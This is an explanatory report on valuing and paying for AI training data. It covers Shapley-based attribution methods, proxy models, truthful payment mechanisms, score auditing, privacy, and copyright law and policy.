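The size of the proxy can also change how much a missing source appears to matter in any game that refills the token budget, because it changes how well repeated text fills the gap. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better when it read text derived from Wikipedia 36 times than when it read it 24 times, but an 80-million-parameter model did clearly better with 24.

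The value of a rewritten text may also depend on model size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding paraphrases works better than repeating the original for models of up to 600 million parameters with little data. It predicts, by extrapolation, that paraphrases stop helping models of seven billion parameters or more with plenty of data. If N2 mostly rewrites N1's stories, N2 could help a small proxy but not a frontier model.

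Other work supports this but doesn't give a simple rule for correcting the scores. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the domains that contributed most varied across six sizes of the Pythia language model, with no pattern common to all six. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate when a developer optimises for mathematics and code jointly, because the proxies haven't trained enough. LinMix's success on MBPP and GSM8K partly addresses this concern, but its proxies were larger, and it built a separate mix for each test.

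### A pricing scheme built on proxies

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, go all the way from proxy runs to a price. They estimate Shapley values by permutation sampling with 64 random orders, and reuse the stored result whenever a coalition comes up again. The Shapley value then enters a formula for the price:

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

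where β sets how much the score matters. The score is a weighted average of four numbers, each rescaled so that the lowest source gets 0 and the highest gets 1. By default, the leave-one-out score counts for 35%, a measure of text quality for 25%, and an influence-function score and the Shapley value for 20% each.

The scheme estimates the effect on a larger model by multiplying the proxy's results by (proxy size ÷ target size)^0.28. Every source gets the same factor, so the ranking cannot change, and rescaling the scores to a range of 0 to 1 cancels the factor. A source would therefore have the same price whether the buyer was training a model with one billion parameters or one trillion.

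Under the formula, an owner also earns money for every token, however low the score. If β is below 1, an owner who doubles an archive by adding copies always earns more, because the doubled token count outweighs any possible fall in the score. When Xu and colleagues duplicated noisy text, the combined score still ranked the best source first, but their test did not measure what the owner would be paid.

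The proxy in Xu and colleagues' experiments is a logistic regression, not a language model, and it uses word counts to tell whether a text belongs to the target task. They took 12 training examples from each of three public datasets and split each set of 12 into four sources, giving 12 sources with three examples each. Exact Shapley values would have taken only 4,095 runs of this tiny model. The estimated Shapley values had an average rank correlation of −0.04 with the proxy's own leave-one-out scores, which were used as the yardstick, so the result shows only that the two methods disagreed. They describe the experiment as preliminary and acknowledge that the scheme depends on sources keeping roughly the same ranking when the model gets larger.

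### Testing a proxy before trusting it

A developer could check that assumption by training a small model and a much larger one on some coalitions, with and without a given source, and comparing how much the source added at each size. With 1% of the operations in Grok 4's training run, it could train about 18,000 models of 1.4 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens each. The sources would have to be large, or grouped, for their effects to be distinguishable from variation between random seeds.

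None of the studies above ran this test on a range of coalitions. The learning-rate study comes closest, since six of its 23 datasets each leave one domain out of the Pile, but these cover only removal from the full set, on models of up to one billion parameters. Until someone runs the test, proxies that need less compute will let a developer estimate the small model's Shapley values more precisely, but won't make those values more accurate for the frontier model. Even after a successful test at 1.4 billion parameters, the developer would still have to extrapolate to a much larger model, so they would want to repeat the test at two or three sizes to see whether the agreement weakens.

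## Scoring sources without training a model for each coalition

Proxy models make each training run smaller, but the developer still needs a run for every coalition in the sample. Several research groups have tried to avoid these runs by estimating what training on a coalition would have produced, using either the model the developer trains anyway or one extra model per source. Each method depends on an assumption about how a model learns from several sources at once.

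### One run or many possible runs

Shapley values computed by retraining describe a training procedure rather than a particular model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue that most people instead want to know what each piece of data contributed to the model a company has deployed. They add that developers usually adjust the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data, so anyone who trains on a coalition has to decide whether to keep the full run's settings or tune them again, and this decision can change the scores.

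A publisher that wants a share of the income from an existing model is concerned with credit in one run, while a developer deciding whether to license the archive for its next model is concerned with value across possible runs. Wang, Mittal and colleagues count it as an advantage that scores from one run are the same each time they are recalculated. But a second run on the same data would give different scores, so this stability does not help to predict the next run.

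### A small game at every training step

Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, gives credit within one run. At each training step, a model reads a batch of examples, and the training algorithm moves the parameters θ. Under plain gradient descent, the move is the sum of the examples' gradients, multiplied by the learning rate η and with the sign reversed. The researchers treat the examples in the batch as players. The utility of a subset S is the amount by which the loss on a test text would have fallen if only the examples in S had moved the parameters:

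u(S) = ℓ(test, θ) − ℓ(test, θ − η × the sum of ∇ℓ(j, θ) over all j in S)

The additivity axiom lets us sum an example's Shapley values over all the steps that used it to get its score for the whole run. Adding up the scores of a source's documents gives a score for the source.

A single step moves the parameters so little that the loss changes almost in a straight line. This gives the first-order approximation:

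u(S) ≈ η × the sum, over all j in S, of ∇ℓ(test, θ) · ∇ℓ(j, θ)

Each example now adds the same amount whichever others are in S, so its Shapley value and its leave-one-out score are both equal to its own term:

φ(j) ≈ η × ∇ℓ(test, θ) · ∇ℓ(j, θ)

The dot product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on example j also lowers the loss on the test text. Other researchers had proposed the same formula in 2020 without using game theory, and called it TracIn.

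Interactions within a step appear only in the second-order approximation, which takes account of curvature:

φ(j) ≈ η × ∇ℓ(test, θ) · ∇ℓ(j, θ) − (η²/2) × ∇ℓ(j, θ)ᵀ H G

Here H is the Hessian of the test loss and G is the sum of the gradients of the whole batch. Each pair of examples now has a dividend, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two examples.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, currently at 0, and its test loss is (4 − θ)²/2. A batch contains an article from N1 and a near-copy from N2, and each would raise θ by 1. Together they lower the loss from 8 to 2. The first-order formula gives each article a score of 4, so the scores add up to 2 more than the actual drop of 6. The second-order term subtracts 1 from each score, which gives 3, the exact Shapley value. Leave-one-out would give each article 2.5.

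Real training steps are far smaller than the one in the example. If each article moved θ by a thousandth as much, the correction would shrink from 1/4 of the first-order score to 1/4,000 of it. The two articles would also usually be in different batches. Most of the overlap between sources therefore affects the scores through the path of training. If N1's article came one step earlier in the example, it would score 3.5 and N2's would score 2.5.

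When a developer shuffles the corpus, such advantages should largely cancel out over thousands of articles, and the two archives should end up with similar scores. Even after shuffling, a website with only a few pages could score much higher or lower depending on when the model trains on them, because test loss usually falls fastest near the start of training.

Training once through shuffled documents resembles a single random order of arrival, with documents instead of sources as players. But a document gets credit only for the fall in loss at its own step. If the code corpus prepares the model to learn from a mathematics archive later, the archive gets the credit for what the model then learns. Wang, Mittal and colleagues interpret the sum of the step utilities as the change in loss if the run had used only part of the data. This holds only if removing the other data would leave the starting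 parameters of every later step unchanged. A model trained without any news would soon have quite different parameters, and we cannot tell from a single run how useful code would be to that model.

### Overhead and results on the Pile

Calculating a separate gradient for every example would slow training severely. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on a single GPU. Training normally processed 76.2 examples per second, but only 4.2 when they calculated the first-order scores directly.

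They avoid most of the slowdown with a shortcut called the ghost dot product. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two much smaller vectors: the layer's input, a, and the error signal that training passes back to the layer, b. The dot product of the gradients of two examples is therefore:

(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

In the simplest case, the shortcut reduces the work for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs from a million multiplications to about 2,000, and training already calculates a and b. With the shortcut, first-order scoring ran at 70.5 examples per second. Second-order scoring ran at 34.4, less than half the normal speed, because it needs another backward pass.

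The shortcut requires the developer to choose the test text before training starts. Someone who later wants scores for a new test could estimate them from saved checkpoints, but the researchers warn that the estimates can depend heavily on which checkpoints are used.

The approximations fit the step games well. In an earlier version of their paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) reported that the error in the predicted change in loss was generally less than 10% for the first-order formula and less than 4% for the second-order one. These tests covered only single steps, so they do not show whether the summed scores predict the effect of retraining without a source.

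A filtering experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers trained GPT-2 on a random part of the Pile and scored every document by its effect on the Pile's own validation set. About 16% had negative second-order scores. Some of these documents may just have been unlike the validation text, but many were clearly low quality. After the researchers removed all documents with negative scores and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. The researchers also ran the comparison on Pythia-410M. The scale of the GPT-2 experiment is unclear, because *Data Shapley in One Training Run* gives the size of the training set as about 10 billion tokens, while its project page gives it as about 160 million.

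They also scored the Pile's domains on a passage of mathematics over the first 10,000 steps. ArXiv papers received far more of the credit than their share of the Pile. The shares changed quickly at first and then settled. The contribution of Pile-CC, a set of general web pages, was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and finally close to zero. The researchers suggest that a model learns grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, and that specialised text matters more afterwards. If they are right, the later gains from arXiv papers depend partly on what the model learned from the web pages, but the web pages get no credit for those gains.

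In another test, Wang, Mittal and colleagues took a Wikipedia passage about a musician from the training data and asked GPT-4 to rewrite it in several ways. When they used a close paraphrase as the test text, the original passage ranked first among about 320,000 training documents. When they used a story on a similar topic that shared hardly any words with the passage, the original still ranked about 142nd on average. They conclude that owners should receive some royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. The ranks support the claim that influence goes beyond copying, but they don't show how large the royalty should be, because a document can rank 142nd and still account for a tiny part of the total influence.

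### When the optimiser is Adam

The formulas above assume plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to rescale the update to each parameter. An example with a large gradient may therefore move the model much less than it would under plain gradient descent. The 2024 version of the paper treated plain gradient descent as a workable approximation to Adam.

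Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found that plain gradient descent is a poor approximation of Adam for scoring data. Scores from separate training runs, one with each optimiser, had a correlation of only 0.11. The optimiser may not account for all of this disagreement, because seed noise alone can make such correlations very low, as in Wang and Jia's test on 20 images. Estimating the optimiser's share would require knowing how well two Adam runs with different seeds agree. A comparison within a single Adam run avoids this problem. In that comparison, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one-step changes in loss, compared with more than 0.99 for a formula designed for Adam.

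The Adam formula replaces the example's gradient with the update Adam would make. It treats the running averages from earlier steps as fixed, so it leaves out the example's effect on later steps through those averages. To keep the calculation fast, Ding and colleagues approximate the rescaling with a straight line, which makes a version of the ghost shortcut possible. On GPT-2 Small, training with this method ran at 95% of normal speed. If a run the size of Grok 4's slowed down by the same proportion, the scores would take roughly as much computing power as the 48 million proxy runs estimated earlier. They would apply to the frontier model itself, but only for the test texts chosen in advance. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the slowdown at that scale.

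Removing low-scoring examples also worked when the model was trained with Adam. Ding and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 examples to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The model was 88.8% accurate without the lowest-scoring tenth, compared with 87.0% after random removal and 85.6% without the highest-scoring tenth. The advantage over random removal was smaller when they removed 20% or 30% of the examples.

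Their comparison with the older method on rewritten text is harder to interpret. Even when the test text partly copied a training passage, the older scores ranked that passage only about 166th out of roughly 1,000, while Wang, Mittal and colleagues had found it ranked first among 320,000. The models and datasets differed, but such a large gap suggests the results depend heavily on the set-up.

### Literature early, science late

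The in-run scores depend on the test text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, published in August 2026, tries to avoid choosing one. It scores an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current parameters and the run's final parameters.

The researchers applied this to 18 training runs from the Pythia family, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each run has 154 public checkpoints, so they could compute the scores without retraining any of the models. Literature tended to move the parameters towards their final values early in training, while science and technology did so later. Some shifts came later in smaller models, but the broad pattern was similar at all sizes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, very few examples moved the parameters away from their final values in the first half of training,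 but about 8–10% did so near the end.

The pattern did not consistently appear when the researchers scored examples by their effect on held-out text from particular domains. Early in training, for example, scientific text scored highest on a scientific test. The shift from literature to science is therefore partly a result of measuring progress by distance. This measure can also give a high score to a source that pulled the model towards a worse result, because it counts any movement towards the final parameters as progress.

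The scores are also approximate, particularly early in training, when literature seems to matter most. The researchers checked them against exact scores, which they calculated by repeating parts of the smallest model's training and saving every step. The correlation was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. The approximation also assumes plain gradient descent, although developers trained the models with an adaptive optimiser.

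### Adding up preference sources

After pretraining, developers adjust a model's behaviour in a stage called alignment, often using preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* trains one model on each preference source and uses these models to calculate how a model trained on any coalition of sources would rank a set of answers. This measures a source's value across possible training sets, but only for the alignment stage.

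The method applies to training algorithms such as DPO and IPO, which start from a reference model and raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It assumes that the developer trains on one source at a time and uses the current model as the new reference for each source. If training reaches the exact optimum every time, a source always shifts the gap between two answers by the same amount, whatever the model learned before. The score of an answer y under coalition S is then:

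log π₀(y) + the sum, over all sources i in S, of [ log π(i, y) − log π₀(y) ]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and π(i, y) is the probability after alignment on source i alone. The result differs from the coalition model's true log-probability only by an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it ranks the answers correctly.

Sources can be complements even though their effects on log-probability are additive. Suppose the base model gives answer B a log-probability 1 higher than answer A, source 1 shifts the gap by 0.8 towards A, and source 2 shifts it by 0.7. Neither source alone changes the model's answer, but together they change it to A. If answering A is worth 1 and answering B is worth 0, each source has a Shapley value of 0.5.

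A copy of source 1 would shift the gap by another 0.8, just as source 2 does. In ordinary training, the developer pools all the data, so adding an exact copy of the only source would leave the optimum unchanged. The scores therefore describe training on one source after another, and they can make two identical sources look like complements.

The exactness assumption is also strong. It requires each source to determine the best shift for every prompt, but a collection of medical questions gives little information about how to answer questions on cooking. The researchers therefore tested how well the formula holds in real training. They split UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, into nine sources by origin and aligned models from four families. For coalitions of three, six and nine sources, they used the formula to calculate the gaps between preferred and rejected answers,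 then compared these with the gaps in models trained on the sources in sequence. The average difference was at most twice the difference between training runs that differed only in seed. Changing the order of the sources made a difference of similar size.

These results support the formula for sequential training. But a discrepancy of up to twice the seed noise may be larger than the effect of a minor source, so small differences between scores are not reliable.

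To calculate the Shapley values, the researchers fixed a set of candidate answers for each prompt and selected the answer with the highest calculated score for each coalition. A reward model, trained to rate answers, then scored the selected answers. This required nine alignment runs instead of 511. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, sources that scored high under one of three reward models mostly scored well under the others. Under the reward model UltraRM, ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the rest, while most of the sources from FLAN, a collection of instruction data, scored close to zero. UltraRM comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, so its scores may reflect some of the same preferences as the data being scored.

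The formula only scores complete answers that already exist, so it cannot generate what a coalition's model would have written. It also doesn't apply to pretraining. Ordinary pretraining has no reference model, and if each stage reached its exact optimum, the model would match the latest source and forget the others. A publisher whose archive was used in pretraining gets no score from this method, because the base model is the empty coalition.

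### Asking the finished image model

*SurrogateSHAP* trains no coalition models at all. It applies to image generators whose training captions name the contributor, such as an artist or a brand. To estimate the utility of a coalition of Van Gogh and Monet, the developer asks the finished model for images in those two styles only, in proportion to the two artists' shares of the data. The utility is the score of that set of images:

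estimated v(S) = F( the images the full model generates for the captions in S )

where F measures, for example, quality or variety. The developer does this for several hundred sampled coalitions and fits decision trees to the results. An existing algorithm then calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly.

The method assumes that training without the other contributors would hardly change the images the model generates for the remaining captions. The error in utility is provably at most L × ε, where ε is the largest such change and L is how strongly the utility responds to it. If the model generates better Van Goghs because it also learned from Gauguin, Gauguin gets no credit. The scores are meant to measure value across possible training sets, but they are based entirely on one trained model.

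The researchers compared the estimates with real training on 100 coalitions in each of three collections. They trained a model from scratch for 20 classes of small photographs, and fine-tuned existing models for 258 post-impressionist artists and 100 fashion brands. The estimates for the photographs had an error of 0.071 on a normalised scale, not much more than the 0.053 between training runs with different seeds. The error was 0.124 for the artists, compared with 0.082 between seeds, and 0.265 for the brands, compared with 0.116, so the assumption held least well for the brands.

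They then tested whether adding up contributors' scores would correctly rank unseen coalitions, each made up of half the contributors. The table shows the rank correlations between these sums and the results of real training. The last column uses Shapley values from briefly fine-tuning a slimmed-down model on each coalition.

| Contributors | Measure | *SurrogateSHAP* | Leave-one-out | Shapley, brief fine-tuning |
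|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 photo classes | Inception Score (quality and variety) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 20 photo classes | FID (distance from real images) | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| 258 artists | Aesthetic rating | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 100 brands | Diversity | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 brands | LPIPS (perceived difference) | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Leave-one-out scores did not predict the results for the artists or the brands, probably because removing one contributor out of a hundred or more has less effect than changing the random seed. The test also favours scores that average over coalitions, but even the best scores predicted the artists' and brands' results only moderately well.

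Evaluating a coalition took 11 minutes instead of 234 for the photographs, 11 instead of 129 for the artists, and 35 instead of 105 for the brands. The method still needed 600 to 800 coalitions. At these speeds, scoring the brands would take about 470 hours, compared with roughly 175 hours to retrain without each brand in turn. Scoring the artists would take about 127 hours, compared with about 554 hours to retrain without each artist in turn.

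The researchers also used the method to trace an unwanted behaviour. A model fine-tuned on skin images from ten hospitals had learned a false association between patients' sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21 in the images it generated. The researchers used the scores to trace this association to one hospital, whose images often showed body hair. When they trained the model without that hospital's data, the correlation almost disappeared. This confirms that the scores identified a source that was useful to remove, but it does not confirm the other nine hospitals' scores.

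Extending this approach to language models would be difficult. A developer can ask an image model for a Monet, but most knowledge in a language model has no caption that ties it to one source. If N1 and N2 both reported an election, the model's answer to a prompt about the election would draw on both archives.

### Judging scores at equal cost

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that developers should test scores of this kind by comparing attribution with simpler ways of choosing pretraining data at the same total cost, including calculating the scores.

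The filtering experiment on GPT-2 looks less impressive by this standard. The second run reached the target loss in 25% fewer steps, but the developer first had to complete a run with scoring on. If both runs stopped at the target loss, they would together use about 1.8 times the compute of a single unfiltered run, assuming first-order scoring. The scores would save compute overall only if the developer could reuse them, for example to filter the data for several later models.

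Matlin and colleagues also stress that past contribution differs from future value. Data that helped a model learn a skill may be redundant once the model has that skill, and data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model has learned the basics. They therefore want developers to find out which properties of the data made it useful and test those properties on new data.

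They also warn that the sum of document scores may not equal the effect of removing the documents as a group. One study they discuss traced a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising short toxic passages during training, instead of removing whole documents, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. A publisher's in-run score is also a sum of document scores, so a developer who wants to know the effect of losing the publisher's whole archive would still have to train a model without it.

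## Using source scores to pay for training data

Even accurate scores could be a poor basis for payment, because data owners would change their behaviour once the scores affected their pay. They could gain by copying or splitting an archive, or by misstating what the data costs to supply.

### Why owners would misstate their costs

*From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025), an early version of *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, studies a market in which data owners report their costs to a developer. These can include the cost of producing the data and any loss of privacy from sharing it. The developer then buys the mix of data with the highest utility after subtracting the reported costs. The paper shows that if the developer pays by leave-one-out or Shapley value, owners can gain by lying about their costs.

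A simplified version of the running example shows why. Suppose that supplying the data costs 1 for the owner of N1, 2 for the owner of N2 and 3 for the owner of the code corpus, in the same units as utility, and that the developer buys each source whole or not at all. If everyone is honest, the developer buys N1 and the code, which together have a utility of 12 and cost 4. The last column shows a payment rule that rewards honesty.

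| Owner | True cost | Leave-one-out payment | Shapley payment | Truthful payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| N2 (not bought) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Code corpus | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | | 6 | 12 | 8 |

N1's leave-one-out payment is 0, as before. Its owner would lose 1 by selling, so the owner does better to report a cost above 2 and keep N1 from being chosen.

The Shapley payment averages over all groups of owners who might have made offers, including some without N2 in which the developer would have bought N1. An honest N1 receives 4 and keeps 3 after its costs. If it reports a cost of 2.5, the developer buys N2 instead, but N1 still receives 4 without having to supply anything.

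In Fan and colleagues' full model, owners can sell more or less of their data. Under leave-one-out payments, a small increase in owner j's reported cost changes its profit at the rate:

(j's reported cost − j's true cost) × change in j's amount + the sum, over the other owners k, of [ k's reported cost × change in k's amount ]

The first part is zero for an honest owner, but the second usually isn't. If j asks for more, the developer buys less from j and more from j's substitutes. The substitutes' extra data helps maintain the model's quality, which supports j's payment, but j bears none of the extra costs. Owners of substitutes therefore have a reason to overstate their costs, and owners of complements may have a reason to understate theirs.

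### Payments that reward honesty

For decades, economists have known rules that avoid this problem. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, an owner is paid the difference its presence makes to everyone else's net benefit. With N1, everyone else's net benefit is the utility of 12 minus the code's cost of 3, which is 9. Without N1, the developer would buy N2 and the code, and the net benefit would be 12 − 2 − 3 = 7. N1 is therefore paid 2. It would still be paid 2 if it reported any other cost below 2, and it would lose the sale if it reported more than 2.

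The Myerson rule gives the same result through a different calculation. It pays the owner's reported cost plus an amount for every higher cost at which the developer would still have bought. N1 would have made the sale at any cost up to 2, so it receives 1 + 1 = 2. Fan and colleagues prove that no truthful rule that covers every owner's costs can pay less than Myerson's. The two rules give the same payments when nothing restricts the amounts the developer can buy, but they can differ when the shares of a training mix have to add up to 100%.

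Payments that encourage owners to report truthfully can exceed the value of the data when sources are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. If N2 withdraws from the example, VCG pays 9 to N1 and 6 to the code corpus, a total of 15 for data with a utility of 12. The researchers show how to avoid such losses when sources are worth less together than separately, but they have no solution for complements. The rules also still require retraining, because VCG payments depend on the utility of the best mix without each owner.

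A harder problem is that the rules assume everyone knows how much the data improves the developer's model. A frontier developer negotiating with a publisher can misstate that too, and then no rule can keep both sides honest, leave nobody worse off, work without a subsidy and still produce the best trades.

Both tests were small simulations, and neither involved training a model. In one, a single buyer estimated an average from three sellers' noisy figures. A seller with a true cost of 5 earned most by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. The Shapley misreport raised the market's total cost by 8%. The paper's 2% figure for leave-one-out was calculated at a report of 6 instead of 9, so the real increase is probably larger. The other test simulated buying a training mix, using a formula for a language model's loss with randomly chosen constants.

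None of this applies when owners do not report costs, as when a law sets a fixed fund and the model has already been trained on the sources, but other objections remain. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) shows that leave-one-out and two approximate Shapley methods gave unstable scores across 12 common ways of filling in missing data. A buyer who controls that choice could use it to lower the price. The paper also warns that scores can undervalue data from marginalised groups, and that owners must hand over their data before they learn what it will earn.

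Scores can guide what a buyer purchases without determining the payment. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) simulates markets in which buyers use scores to decide what to buy, and sellers take that into account when they set prices.

### What outsiders can learn about the data

A developer has the training data, code and computing power to calculate Shapley values, while the owner of a source usually has only its own archive and may not know whether the developer used it. To calculate the values, anyone outside the developer would need at least a list of the sources and the amount of text from each.

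The EU's public summary of training content names only the largest scraped domains. These could serve as a rough list of players, but a domain does not identify who owns the text on it, since one social network hosts the writing of millions of people.

Under the template that the European Commission published in July 2025, developers have to disclose little about licensed data, on the grounds that the owners already know what they licensed. They have to name other private datasets only if these are publicly known. The template does not require developers to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. For each type of data, such as text or images, they report the amount only by choosing one of three very broad ranges. Owners of unlisted domains can ask whether a developer scraped them, but the developer does not have to answer.

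The European Commission left these details out partly to protect trade secrets, because a precise list of sources and proportions would help competitors copy a training mix. The summary also has a different purpose, which the Commission's FAQ describes as helping owners judge whether developers met the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Models already on the market when the duty took effect in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

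A California bill, A.B. 412, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that nobody could comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works and some owners register software without making the code public. Mullin also expects the largest companies to benefit, because smaller ones could not afford to try.

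### Checking a developer's scores

Disclosing the scores would not be enough on its own, because few outsiders would have the computing power to recalculate them. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) propose a way for an auditor to check the scores with much less computing power than it took to calculate them.

In this scheme, the scores of the sources in a random subset add up to a prediction of how a model trained on that subset will behave. An auditor could train models on a few random subsets and measure the predictions' error, but this would not reveal whether better scores exist. Suppose the developer's scores have an average squared error of 0.22, while the best possible scores have an error of 0.022. The developer may have halved every score to halve its payments, but the auditor would see only the error of 0.22, which might look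 normal for a complicated model.

The auditor therefore needs to know the smallest error that any scores could achieve. It can estimate this without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on subsets that overlap to different degrees. How quickly the models' results diverge as the overlap shrinks indicates how much of the variation separate scores can explain. The protocol makes the developer do most of this training:

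1. The auditor sends the developer a list of random subsets, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models. If any of them differs from the developer's version, the auditor rejects the scores.
4. The auditor uses the models to estimate both the error of the developer's scores and the smallest possible error. It accepts the scores if the two are within a chosen tolerance, ε.

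A developer that falsifies many models will probably fail the check in step 3, and falsifying only a few does not distort the estimates enough to matter. For a tolerance of ε, the developer trains on the order of 1/ε³ models and the auditor on the order of 1/ε², however many sources there are. If we ignore constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 1,000 models for the developer and 100 for the auditor.

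But ε limits only the total error, so it does little to protect a small owner. Suppose 1,000 sources have equal scores, and the utility is rescaled so that its variance across random subsets is 1. Cutting one owner's score to zero adds at most 0.001 to the squared error. To detect that, the auditor would need ε below 0.001, which takes about a million models by the same rough count.

The auditor also needs the training data, so it would have to be a regulator or a trusted firm rather than a rival publisher. Both sides start from an agreed dataset, but the protocol does not prove that the developer trained its commercial model on it. Step 3 requires training to be reproducible, which is difficult when a run is spread over thousands of chips. No auditor could retrain a frontier model 100 times, so in practice the protocol would certify scores for small proxy models. These scores also would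 not be Shapley values, because the best-fitting numbers are Banzhaf values when each source has an even chance of being in a subset.

### What published scores reveal

Fu and colleagues warn that a score can reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, and whether it was rare or unusually influential. Someone who sees scores for several models or test sets can combine them to learn more.

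The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, for any set of results O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record:

probability of O with D ≤ e^ε × (probability of O with D′) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection, and this ε is unrelated to the auditor's tolerance. The protection conflicts with scoring, because a score is supposed to measure how much difference a record makes, and enough noise to hide a record's presence often also hides the differences between scores. The problem is worst for rare examples, which can be both the most valuable and the most sensitive.

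Fu and colleagues write about single records. A publisher whose domain is already in a public summary has less to hide, but competitors could still learn from its score how much its archive is worth. Showing each owner only its own score is safer, but that score can still reveal information about other sources. In the running example, N1's Shapley value rises from 3.67 to 8 when N2 withdraws. N1's owner could guess from this increase that its main rival had left, and ask for more money.

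### Attribution-based payment in practice

Some companies already pay sources based on attribution, but they measure a source's influence on outputs rather than its contribution to training a frontier model. Parallel does this with Index, its product for AI agents. Another startup, ProRata, has offered publishers half the revenue from its answer engine, Gist, divided according to how much each publisher's articles contributed to the answers. Attribution is easier in these systems because they look up documents while answering and can record which ones they used.

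Music licensing comes closer to payment for training. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM launched a licence for training AI on its members' songs. The licence relies on technology from a company called Sureel to trace generated music to the songs that influenced it. Songs are still scored separately for each output, as in the royalty scheme Wang and colleagues proposed.

### Flat sums and lost profits

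The largest known payment to authors over AI training data did not depend on any score. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The payment was therefore for the copying rather than for the books' contribution to the model.

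Paying a flat sum for each book requires only a list of the books and their owners. Authors also don't have to prove that a single book improved a model, an effect Meta called negligible in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But a standard reference work earns as much as a forgotten novel, and authors whose books the developer bought legally get nothing.

American courts currently have little use for contribution scores, because fair use depends on how a use affects the market for a work. Judges also disagree about which market losses count. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), the Copyright Office and the judge in *Kadrey* took seriously the argument that AI output could flood the market, while the court in *Bartz* rejected it.

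The economist Joshua Gans proposes compensating copyright owners directly for their losses. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) assumes that developers cannot negotiate with the owners of so many works. In its model, compensation after the fact can produce higher overall welfare than either full copyright or none. An earlier presentation, *Copyright Policy Options for Generative AI* (2024), includes a threshold below which the developer owes nothing and above which it owes full compensation.

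Gans developed the idea in his October 2026 *Network Law Review* essay "Permission to Learn". Developers could train on any content without permission. Creators whose losses passed the threshold could then claim the profits they would have made without the AI, minus the profits they actually made. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Gans argues that most creators probably suffer no damage, so they still have an incentive to create. Developers would also have a reason to prevent outputs that replace the originals.

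Payments based on owners' losses can be very different from payments based on contribution scores. A programming manual might greatly improve a model without losing any sales. N1 has a leave-one-out score of 0, but its owner could lose most of its readers to a chatbot that summarises the news.

Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, objects that creators would have to pay to prove their own claims. A novelist whose income has fallen would need to hire experts to show that an AI caused the loss. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect, and the economic model avoids the problem by assuming that everyone can see each creator's losses. Brinsa also warns that if courts first accept that training is fair use and Congress then never creates the new remedy, creators lose their claim over training and get nothing in return.

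*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes strengthening the owners' position by giving them an exclusive right to license their works for AI training. Owners and developers would then negotiate the price, and either side could offer scores as evidence.

### A levy, and a place for group scores

In Europe, copyright owners may have little to bargain with unless the law changes. Advocate General Szpunar gave the EU's Court of Justice a non-binding opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical but addressed them anyway. He accepted that training involves copying protected works, but concluded that this neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms their owners.

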